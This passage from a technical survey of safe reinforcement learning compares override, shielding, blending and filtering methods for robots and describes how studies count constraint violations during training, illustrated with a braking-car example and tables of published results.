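Recovery RL did much worse without the recorded violations. Its performance fell far less when the critic and recovery policy did not learn during the task. In a task where a robot had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good results, while the main experiment used 20,000.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same signal could be used to call a human. A human could help if the recovery policy had chosen badly, but not if the signal had come too late for anyone to act.

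### Comparing an action with the fallback

A fixed threshold works poorly where even the conservative policy is at high risk. Every proposal then fails the test, and the task policy never acts. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, therefore compare the two policies. Their algorithm, SAILR, overrides an action if

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

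where μ is the conservative policy, Q(s, μ) is its own risk in that state and η is the tolerance. On the wet road, where the brakes fail one time in a hundred, braking at (12, 4) carries a risk of about 0.04% and coasting a risk of about 3.0%. A tolerance of one percentage point rules out coasting.

When a crash is unavoidable, the comparison no longer restricts the agent. At (6, 4), every action ends in a crash, so accelerating is no riskier than braking and the rule allows it. The car then hits the wall at 4 m/s or more instead of 1 m/s. Wagener and colleagues consider it an advantage that the override switches off where the conservative policy can't prevent a violation, since the agent can then explore. This makes sense if all violations are equally bad, but a driver would still want to brake to reduce the impact.

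With exact risk estimates, the combined policy's risk is provably at most η/(1 − γ) higher than the conservative policy's, where η is the tolerance per decision. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points can therefore add up to 10 points over a run. The conservative policy needs to be safe only from the starting states. Among the safest rules of this kind, one that falls back on the best possible safety policy leaves the agent the most room to explore, so improving the fallback gives the task policy more freedom.

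In simulation, Wagener and colleagues trained a point robot to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted area, and a two-legged running robot to keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than constrained optimisation methods.

### Shields with a risk budget

In *shielding*, a program computes in advance which actions could break a formal rule, such as the hospital robot's rule about disinfection, and replaces them during learning. The original version needs a model of everything that might happen and blocks any action that could lead to a violation. *Probabilistic shielding* blocks an action only if the probability of a violation is too high, which usually requires knowing the transition probabilities.

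ProbShield, a 2025 method, gives the agent a total risk budget and lets it divide the budget among the possible next states. If the budget is 4% and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent might accept an 8% risk in one state and none in the other, because the average is still 4%. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, letting the agent divide the budget preserves the best policy within that budget but makes learning harder, because the agent has to choose both an action and a way to divide the risk.

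Their own method, RECREG, has a simpler choice. It allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the conservative policy is below the limit for that step. When both methods knew the true probabilities, RECREG earned more in all four test tasks:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
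| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported error.

Dividing the budget equally between steps wastes much of it. Goodall and Belardinelli instead suggest subtracting only the risk of a violation in the current step and carrying the remaining budget forward. Subtracting the action's whole future risk would count the same risk again at the next step.

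They also object to the safe region in Recovery RL, whose critic estimates the risk of continuing with the combined policy (the task policy and its override). Suppose the task policy always accelerates at (8, 4), and the override test misses this one time in ten. Coasting from (12, 4) to (8, 4) then leaves the combined policy with at least a 10% risk of crashing, so Recovery RL would forbid coasting if its threshold were 5%. RECREG would allow it, because a car that brakes from (8, 4) stops 2 m from the wall.

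The objection is correct if the override works at the next step, because the conservative policy can wait until then. But if the override fails one time in ten, the car's actual risk is 10%. Recovery RL's extra caution partly compensates for its unreliable test, while RECREG relies on the next test being right.

Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG met its safety target in almost all of their small test environments, while the other methods, including Recovery RL, were less consistent. These figures come from the last 100 runs of training, so they provide little evidence about safety earlier in training. They also describe Recovery RL's critic as following the task policy, whereas the original method trains it on the combined policy. If the comparison used the task policy alone, Recovery RL would have looked more cautious than it is.

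RECREG's guarantee holds from the first step only if the transition probabilities are known. If the agent has to estimate them, the proof requires it to try every action in every state a number of times that grows with

$$\left(\frac{H^*}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|,$$

where H* is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent, ε′ is the permitted error and |S| is the number of states. For ten steps, an error of 1% and 100 states, this is 100 million tries for each action in each state, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The dangerous actions are included, so the agent would cause many violations before the guarantee applied. A version that learns the risks directly is guaranteed only to converge to safe behaviour.

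For larger problems, the researchers combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate. However, the proofs apply here only to the extent that the learned model is accurate.

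### What the task policy learns from an override

When the conservative policy overrides the task policy, the agent takes a different action from the one the task policy proposed. The program must learn from one of these two actions, and the wrong choice can make the task policy depend on overrides.

A task policy that always accelerates would crash the car without the override. If the car starts at rest ten metres from the wall, the test allows the first three accelerations, which take the car to (4, 3). It blocks the next three, and the conservative policy brakes to a stop one metre from the wall. The car parks in six seconds, the fastest possible time.

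To compare the ways of learning from this, suppose the car earns 1 for every second it is parked and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows what the task policy learns about its options at (4, 3):

| What the program records | Value of accelerating | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, with what actually followed | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Only the executed action | the initial guess | 8.1 |
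| The proposed action, with a penalty of −1 and the end of the run | −1 | 8.1 |
| Zero for the proposed action, and the true outcome for the executed one | 0 | 8.1 |

If the program records only the executed action, it learns about braking but not about accelerating. If it initially overestimated the value of accelerating, the task policy can keep proposing that action indefinitely.

Recovery RL records the task policy's proposed action together with the result of the recovery action, so the task policy learns as if the override were part of the environment. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the agent rarely completed the block task without this relabelling. But relabelling also makes accelerating and braking look equally good, so the task policy has no reason to learn to brake.

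This matters even if nobody ever removes the override. A policy that brakes by itself at (4, 3) makes no dangerous proposals for a faulty test to miss. The policy that always accelerates makes three before it parks, so a test that misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000 would allow about three crashes in 1,000 runs.

SAILR uses the penalty and, for the task policy, ends the run at the moment of the override, while the conservative policy brings the real agent to safety. Wagener and colleagues prove that if learning comes close to the best solution, the trained policy is almost as safe as the conservative policy, even without the override. The loss in return depends on how often the best task policy would trigger an override. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, a 1% chance of an override lowers the return by at most 2 points, plus any shortfall from the learning algorithm itself.

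The penalty fails if the rule blocks every action in some state, because the task policy is then penalized whatever it does there. The policy may still learn to enter that state if the reward it collects on the way outweighs the penalty. In the running-robot experiment, a simple rule based on predicted height had no violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the override. They suspect that the rule left some states without a permitted action. A rule that looked several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the override.

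RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero and also learns from the executed action. Its proof requires nonnegative rewards. With the car's original reward of −1 per second, for example, braking at (4, 3) has a value of −3. A rejected acceleration, valued at zero, would look better, so the task policy would learn to seek overrides.

### Blending instead of switching

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that the abrupt switch itself disrupts learning. If several dangerous proposals all lead to the same replacement, the agent cannot learn which of them was less bad. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

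$$u = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^p-1}.$$

Here m is a safety margin scaled from 0 at the boundary to 1 well inside the safe region, and p sets how late the conservative policy gains influence. Halfway to the boundary, the conservative policy's share λ is 38% with p = 1 but only 8% with p = 5, and at the boundary it is 100% whatever the value of p. The mixture also reduces random exploration near danger, because it scales the random part of the task policy's action by 1 − λ.

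A mixture of two permitted actions is always permitted, but it may not be safe. If one policy steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their actions steers the vehicle straight into it. AutoSafe therefore still switches fully to a certified safe controller when no safety margin remains. Designing that controller requires a model of the system.

Four simulated tasks compared AutoSafe with a hard switch, averaged over five training runs:

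| Task | Hard switch: return | Hard switch: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

Blending helped most with the drone, and the hard switch did slightly better at glucose control. For the four-legged robot, the difference between the two methods was small compared with the variation between runs.

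A further experiment shows how overrides can stall a task policy's learning. The safe controller moved the cart to the centre of its track, and the task required a position 0, 10 or 20 cm from the centre. With a hard switch and either off-centre target, the rate of overrides stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the errors in the agent's value estimates grew sharply. With blending, the safe controller's share kept falling.

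The agent also learns p from task reward. When the target was further from the centre, it chose a higher p, which reduced the safe controller's influence. This prevents needless caution, but it also lets the agent partly decide how closely it is supervised. Only the limits on p and the full takeover at the boundary are outside its control.

Cao and colleagues also trained a policy on a real cart with a pole, in three runs. A small on-board computer selected actions 50 times a second, while a separate workstation updated the policy. They report that the cart operated safely as its performance improved, and that the safe controller's share declined over time.

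### Continue, abort or fall

Switching to a single fallback or blending is not enough for a humanoid robot in the middle of a flip, because sometimes it can still land on its feet and sometimes it can at best protect its head. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the robot two conservative policies, one that abandons the flip and tries to land upright and one that falls with as little damage as possible.

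VAPS uses two networks to predict whether a robot performing a flip would avoid a fall over the next second if it continued the flip or aborted it. The robot continues as long as the prediction for continuing is above 0.2. Otherwise, it aborts if the prediction for aborting is above 0.87, and falls protectively if not. It keeps checking during an abort and can still switch to the protective fall, but never returns to the flip. The 0.2 threshold was chosen to keep false alarms to at most 1% of stable flips.

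They disturbed a simulated Unitree G1 robot at random during front flips:

| Available policies | Completed flips | Falls | Head hits the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Flip and abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Flip and protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| All three | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

All three versions with a fallback use the same alarm, so they complete the same share of flips. The robot with all three policies falls far more often than the one that always aborts. Its high threshold for aborting evidently makes it fall on purpose in many cases where it could have landed on its feet. This is sensible if a broken head is much worse than an ordinary fall, but if the two were closer in severity, a lower threshold would be better.

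Ju and colleagues also tried training a single network to flip, fall safely and decide when to give up the flip. With the network that had the fewest head impacts, the robot still hit its head in 10.1% of flips and completed 56.3%. Such networks partly learned how to fall, but not when to give up the flip. Training the predictors on the states in which each policy actually takes over affected their performance more than the network design, the length of the observation history and the choice of sensors combined.

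In side-flip trials on a real LimX Oli robot, the researchers raised the alarm threshold to 0.3 to provoke more takeovers. The policy VAPS selected succeeded in 15 of 18 trials, including 9 of the 10 in which the robot switched to an abort and stayed with it.

The flip policy was already trained and did not change in these trials, so the results do not measure violations during learning. The closest test applied VAPS to 16 snapshots of a flip policy saved during its training. VAPS protected the head in every snapshot without reducing the number of completed flips. But each new flip policy needs a retrained predictor, which would soon be out of date if the policy changed with every update.

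## Measuring violations during learning

In a paper's results, "fewer violations" may mean fewer over all of training, fewer per episode, or fewer after training. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Four ways to count

The *total over training* is the number of violations from the first training step to the last. A *violation rate* divides that total by the number of steps or episodes, where an episode is one run of the task. The count *before a target score* stops once the agent performs the task well enough. The *final violation rate* covers only the end of training or tests of the finished policy.

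Suppose two methods each train for 100,000 steps. Method A learns from a penalty and commits 60, 40, 20 and 0 violations in the four quarters of training. Its episodes last 50 steps on average, and it reaches the target score after the first quarter. Method B has a cautious override and commits 20 violations in every quarter. Its episodes last 200 steps, and it reaches the target only at the end. All the numbers in this table are invented:

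| Metric | Method A | Method B | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violations | 120 | 80 | B |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 1.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Violations per 100 episodes | 6 | 16 | A |
| Violations before the target score | 60 | 80 | A |
| Violations per 1,000 steps in the last quarter | 0 | 0.8 | A |

The best metric depends on which violations cause damage. If every violation breaks part of a real robot and training lasts a fixed time, the total number of violations matters most. If engineers stop training once the agent reaches a target score, the relevant number is the violations up to that point. If all training takes place in a simulator, only the violation rate at the end of training matters.

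Counting violations until an agent reaches a target score also reveals agents that are safe because they achieve little. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), a comparison method called CPQ had the fewest total violations but never earned an acceptable reward. However, this count misses violations that occur after the agent reaches the target. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent without a shield that reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

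*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead groups episodes by return and compares methods only within each group. For a cart with a pole, it also measures severity as the average number of degrees by which the pole's tilt exceeds 7°. Unlike a plain count of violations, this measure distinguishes a tilt of 8° from one of 30°. If the tilt over four steps is 5°, 8°, 10° and 6°, the excess is 0°, 1°, 3° and 0°, and the severity is their average, 1°.

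The timing of violations can also be a metric. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which 90% of all violations had occurred. If violations are spread evenly within each quarter, this point comes after 60% of training for method A and after 90% for method B. An early point means that the agent became safer, but it is not evidence that the total number of violations was small.

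### Exploring and being tested

Many agents take some random actions while they gather data but none when researchers test them. For example, the car that acts at random one time in ten crashes in about 19% of its approaches, but never in a test with the random actions switched off. A graph of test results throughout training can therefore show zero violations even though the agent crashes regularly while gathering data.

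*CAPSULE* (2026) reports only test results, from ten episodes run after each policy update, so its figures leave out violations committed while gathering data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports violations during testing and during data gathering separately. The two figures are identical for its on-policy comparison methods, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour.

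### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

Researchers who propose a method also choose the tasks and the methods to compare it with, and they usually know best how to tune their own. Comparisons that test several methods under the same conditions are therefore more informative. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) is an early example that compared three ways of restricting an agent to permitted actions. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action when the agent proposes an unsafe one. *Action projection* picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. *Action masking* lets the agent choose only among permitted actions.

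The agents had to balance a pendulum and hold a simulated drone in place while small random disturbances pushed it. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. The researchers computed a set of protected states in advance and used the same set for all three methods. They tested each method with five learning algorithms and trained every combination ten times.

None of the three methods allowed a violation during training, as expected, because the proof by induction from the previous section applies whenever the test is exact. Unprotected agents committed violations in both tasks, even after their learning had levelled off. The absence of violations confirms that the software worked, but all three methods had the same result, so Krasowski and colleagues compared them by reward and by *intervention rate*, the share of steps in which the safety mechanism changed the agent's action.

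The table shows results for the drone from 30 test episodes after training, for two of the algorithms, TD3 and PPO. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is in brackets:

| Protection | TD3 | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a random permitted action | −0.19 (12%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| Replacement by a fixed safe controller | −0.26 (5%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) |
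| Projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

Masking has no comparable intervention rate, because the agent never proposes a forbidden action. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement did best on average over all five algorithms, but a different method does best in each column of the table. With PPO, many of the gaps are also no larger than the reported standard deviations.

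The second row is the closest to a conservative policy because a controller designed for safety takes over. This controller did not consistently beat a random choice among permitted actions. That result may not carry over to other systems, since choosing randomly requires having the full set of permitted actions, while the controller has to supply only one.

The intervention rate shows how much of the safety comes from the task policy. With continuous PPO, projection still corrected nearly half of all actions after training. Agents that were also penalized for each correction earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest corrections. For projection with discrete PPO, the penalty reduced interventions from 46% to 2% of steps.

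Both systems are small, with two variables for the pendulum and six for the drone. The method also requires a model whose errors have known limits. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks before anyone draws firmer conclusions about which method is best.

### Seven methods on a faster benchmark

For larger robots, most comparisons use Safety Gym or one of its successors. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and proposed the average cost over all of training as a metric. Safety-Gymnasium extended Safety Gym in 2023. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt and extended this kind of benchmark to run on graphics processors. It has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, and in another, a six-legged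 robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the floor.

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. They trained each method ten times per task, for 500 million steps. They call a finished policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, so a safe policy may still commit violations. The table shows the percentage of the eight tasks on which each method was safe. A method wins a task if it is safe and earns the highest reward:

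| Method | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian method with an adjustable weight | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | The same, with a more responsive weight | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
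| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy exceeds the limit | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

PPOLag was safe most often but rarely earned the highest reward, while P3O won the most tasks but exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of them. These results show what constrained learning achieves without an override, since none of the methods has a conservative policy or a takeover rule. There are therefore no interventions to count, and the benchmark can't measure how much an override would add.

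Tomilin and colleagues also measured four of the methods during training, at the easiest level. Their metric is

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt,$$

where C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps, d is the limit of 25 and T is the length of training. If the cost is 75 in the first quarter of training and 20 afterwards, the policy exceeds the limit by 50 for a quarter of the time. That averages 12.5, or half the limit, so the result is 0.5. The later costs of 20 do not make up for the earlier excess.

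P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest cumulative violation on every task except one. On the humanoid speed task, it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average over training. PPOPID had a lower cumulative violation than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded the limit, although the two looked similar at the end of training.

On the humanoid speed task, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training, but all four finished within it. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task, and a robot that hardly moves cannot break a speed limit. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, the comparison methods likewise had almost no cost on a humanoid task because the robot never walked fast enough. On two other CRAX tasks, even ordinary PPO stayed within the limit at the easiest level, so low costs there are not evidence that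 the safe methods work.

An agent can also commit many violations and still have a cumulative violation of zero. Suppose each violation costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent commits 24 violations in every episode, which is within the limit. Its cumulative violation stays at zero, but over 500 million steps it commits 12 million violations. Wagner and colleagues therefore set the limit to zero for every method they compare, and report the probability of a safe episode alongside the average cost.

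### How many training runs a comparison needs

Learning depends on chance, so two training runs of the same method can end very differently. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times at the easiest level and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer runs. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average result. It shrank to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five, then narrowed only slowly. On two tasks, the interval was narrower for three runs than for 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

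Settings can affect results as much as the choice of method. On a task where a robot pushes a block, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS, which had been leading. Researchers who tune their own method carefully and leave the others at their default settings can produce a similar reversal.

Small counts add uncertainty. Suppose an old method has 10 violations and a new one has 5 over the same number of episodes. If both are equally safe and violations are independent, each of the 15 violations is equally likely to have come from either method. The new method would then have 5 or fewer about 15% of the time, so a reported drop by half could easily be due to chance.

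### Violations that move elsewhere

An agent can commit few violations while it learns a task because it committed others in earlier practice. For the cart of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, for example, the count of at most 27 violations excludes any that occurred during the safety policy's 2 million steps of practice. At a hypothetical rate of one failure per 1,000 steps, that practice would add 2,000 violations.

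In another example, Tomilin and colleagues first trained ordinary PPO on the hardest version of a task with no safety limit, then used the resulting policy as the starting point for a safe method. This improved final performance on one walking task. Counting violations only after the safe method took over would leave out those from the half of training in which nothing discouraged them.

A full count has an entry for each stage:

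| Stage | What a count can leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording data | Violations by people or by earlier agents | Recovery RL's researchers steered into obstacles on purpose |
| Pretraining | Violations while the conservative policy or safety critic learns | The cart's 2 million steps of practice |
| Choosing settings | Violations in training runs that no paper reports | Rahtz and colleagues compared settings by letting agents act in the game itself |
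| Learning the task | Violations during exploration, if only tests count | *CAPSULE* |
| Testing | Violations in test episodes, if only training counts | Any final test on a real machine |
| Deployment | Violations after learning ends | The agents of Kazantzidis and colleagues, which still hit potholes and other cars |

Each entry should state whether the violations happened in simulation or in the real world, because moving them from a road into a simulator is a real improvement. Ray and colleagues observe that agents typically train mostly or entirely in simulation, but they expect a shift towards real-world training, after which the entries for recording and pretraining would describe real damage.

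Choosing the settings can easily cause more violations than a paper reports. If a team tries 20 combinations of settings on a real robot and each training run causes 50 violations, the total is 1,000, but the paper may report only the 50 from the best run.

Some early violations can lead to fewer violations later. Suppose training a conservative policy causes 5,000 violations, and the policy then prevents 400 in each new task. After 13 tasks, it has prevented more violations than its training caused. For a single task, training without the policy would have been safer, unless the 5,000 violations were simulated and the 400 would have been real.

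### What zero violations shows

A record without violations does not prove that the violation rate is zero. Suppose every episode has the same probability p of a violation, and the episodes are independent. The probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

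For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy has no violations in 10,000 test episodes, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.03%, or three per 10,000 episodes. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no violations would have been less than 5%. Lower nonzero rates remain quite possible, since a policy that averages one violation per 10,000 episodes would pass the same test 37% of the time. At the upper bound, a million episodes of use would produce about 300 violations.

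For short tests the approximation is slightly too high, so this table gives the exact bounds:

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

To show that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes, a tester would need about 3 million episodes without a violation. Counting steps instead of episodes does not give the tester more evidence, because the steps within an episode depend on each other. For example, a car that starts at rest far from the wall can't crash in its first seconds, whatever its policy.

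Episodes can also share a common cause of violations, such as a fault in the policy being tested. Yun and colleagues report 10,000 clean test episodes for each system, but these came from ten trained policies with 1,000 episodes each. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.03% for the average of those ten policies and 0.3% for any single one. The sample size for estimating how often training produces a faulty policy is only ten, and ten good policies are compatible with a fault in up to 26% of training runs.

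Yun and colleagues also report the lowest safety rate of any single policy. This is useful because an average can hide an unsafe policy. If nine policies never fail and one fails in 1% of episodes, the average is still 99.9%. They used separate episodes to choose which version of each policy to test, since using the same episodes for both would have favoured versions that did well by chance. Their method also comes with a proof, so the case for its safety doesn't depend only on test results.

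The bound is weakest during learning, because p changes as the policy changes. A record of 10,000 training episodes without a violation still limits the average risk during those episodes, but not the risk of the current policy. Suppose the agent takes no risks for 9,900 episodes, then discovers a faster route that causes a violation 2% of the time and uses it for the last 100. There is a 13% chance that no violation has happened yet, and the average risk is only 0.02%, although the current policy's risk is 2%.

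Such late changes do occur. For example, the Road Runner agent discovered a spot where the Blocker failed. Earlier episodes came from policies that had not yet learned to use that spot, so more of those episodes would not have revealed the problem.

To apply the bound to a particular policy, a tester has to stop the learning and run that policy in new episodes under the conditions in which it will operate. If learning then resumes, the result applies only to the saved version.

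## The cost of too much caution, and ways to reduce it

Too much caution keeps an agent out of states it needs to visit and stops it from collecting data there. In the extreme case, the agent learns to do nothing, like a car that would pass all of these safety tests by never moving but would also never park.

### What caution costs the car

Suppose the car starts at rest, 37 m from the wall, and has to park at 1 m. With 16 m left, it can still stop from 6 m/s, but its state is truly safe only up to 4 m/s. The table compares the fastest runs when the car may enter every recoverable state and when it may enter only truly safe ones:

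| Allowed states | Highest speed at 16 m | Closest stopping point | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recoverable states | 6 m/s | 1 m | 12 seconds |
| Truly safe states only | 4 m/s | 4 m | 15 seconds |

Too much caution can also keep the car from ever parking, which is worse than losing time. From a standstill at 4 m, moving forward leads to (3, 1), which is only marginally safe, so the more cautious car stays at 4 m forever. With a reward of −1 per second until it parks and γ = 0.99, its return is −100 instead of −11.4.

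Caution can also prevent an agent from finding out that it is too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and avoids them, and so never gets the practice that would correct this belief. In a related problem, the safety policy for the cart of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues prevented most failures but also kept the cart from reaching some of its goals.

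### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loss is avoidable. A *safety filter* is a takeover rule combined with its conservative policy. The paper calls a filter φ *perfect* if it replaces every action that could lead out of the recoverable set with one that cannot, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

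Their theorem shows that an agent training with a perfect filter never enters the unsafe set, and that any learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it. It also shows that if the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any completely safe policy can achieve.

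The last part follows from comparing two ways of choosing an action:

$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}$$

The left side lets the agent propose any action and then applies the filter, while the right side lets the agent choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter always outputs a safe action, and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. Both problems therefore have the same optimal values. For example, at (16, 6) only braking is safe, so the filter changes all three proposals to braking. At (22, 5) every action is safe, so the filter changes nothing, and the 12-second run remains available.

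The theorem holds if the agent starts in the recoverable set, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change. The same filter must also stay in place after training. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks only if the dynamics and the unsafe set stay the same.

The theorem says that a policy with a perfect filter performs as well as the best policy that has no risk at all. On the wet road, where the brakes can fail, a perfect filter would never let the car set off. The theorem still holds there, because the best completely safe policy also keeps the car still.

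The theorem also measures only lost return. The abrupt interventions that Rao and colleagues criticise can be a serious problem when a person shares the controls, but they don't affect the return unless the reward penalises them.

### What the experiments tested

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled robot on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In one, it had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other, drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They compared two filters, both with a learned fallback policy. One used a learned value function to judge whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot came almost to a stop without a violation.

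In five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with an unfiltered agent or a constrained learning method. Agents trained with either filter reached final returns at least as high as both of these alternatives. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster than the unfiltered agent and ended with a clearly higher return, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

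These results show that a good filter need not hurt performance, but they leave out much of the work needed to build one. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, while task learning took only 100,000 or 150,000. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the learned filter on each task and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. The simulating filter needs an accurate simulator, and it works here because a stationary robot is safe.

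### When the filter guards too small a set

If a filter keeps the agent in a smaller set than the recoverable one, the same proof shows only that the agent can learn the best policy within that smaller set. For the car confined to truly safe states, the best policy is to wait at 4 m, and more training will not improve it.

Like Goodall and Belardinelli, Zhang and colleagues object that Recovery RL's critic judges an action by what the task policy would do next. The critic therefore accepts too few actions as safe early in training, when the task policy still performs badly. Their method, DEA-RRL, instead estimates the risk of taking the action and then switching to the safest available policy. It blocks only actions that lead to a *dead end*, their term for an irrecoverable state.

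The new boundary can't be stricter than the old one at the same threshold. If Q* is the risk under the safest policy and Q^task the risk under the task policy, then

$$Q^*(s,a) \le Q^{\text{task}}(s,a)$$

for every state and action, because no policy has a lower risk than the safest one. Any action that passes the old test therefore also passes the new one.

Without randomness, the new test can also be exact. An action that leads to a recoverable state has a Q* of zero. If every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, an action that leads to a dead end has a Q* of at least γ^H. For a car with a top speed of 6 m/s, H is 5, so with γ = 0.9, any threshold between 0 and 0.59 separates the two kinds of action. Zhang and colleagues chose a small threshold to allow for errors in the learned critic.

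They tested the method on five navigation tasks in which any violation ended the run. Each cell gives the average return after training and the number of violations during training:

| Task | No safety method | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles | 2.8 / 1,642 | 2.8 / 311 | 2.9 / 119 |
| Changing obstacles | 17.4 / 3,330 | 7.5 / 92 | 20.8 / 86 |
| Point robot | 12.6 / 12,375 | 1.2 / 408 | 14.1 / 236 |
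| Car robot | 16.7 / 14,850 | 1.8 / 1,006 | 15.4 / 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 17.0 / 31,450 | 7.0 / 546 | 7.0 / 706 |

On the point and car tasks, Recovery RL lost around 90% of the unprotected agent's return, while DEA-RRL lost little or none of it and had fewer violations than Recovery RL. On the four-legged robot, DEA-RRL had more violations than Recovery RL, and its return was not meaningfully higher. After training, DEA-RRL also violated the constraints more often than Recovery RL on two tasks. One was the car task, where DEA-RRL violated them in 9.1% of test runs, compared with 4.3% for Recovery RL.

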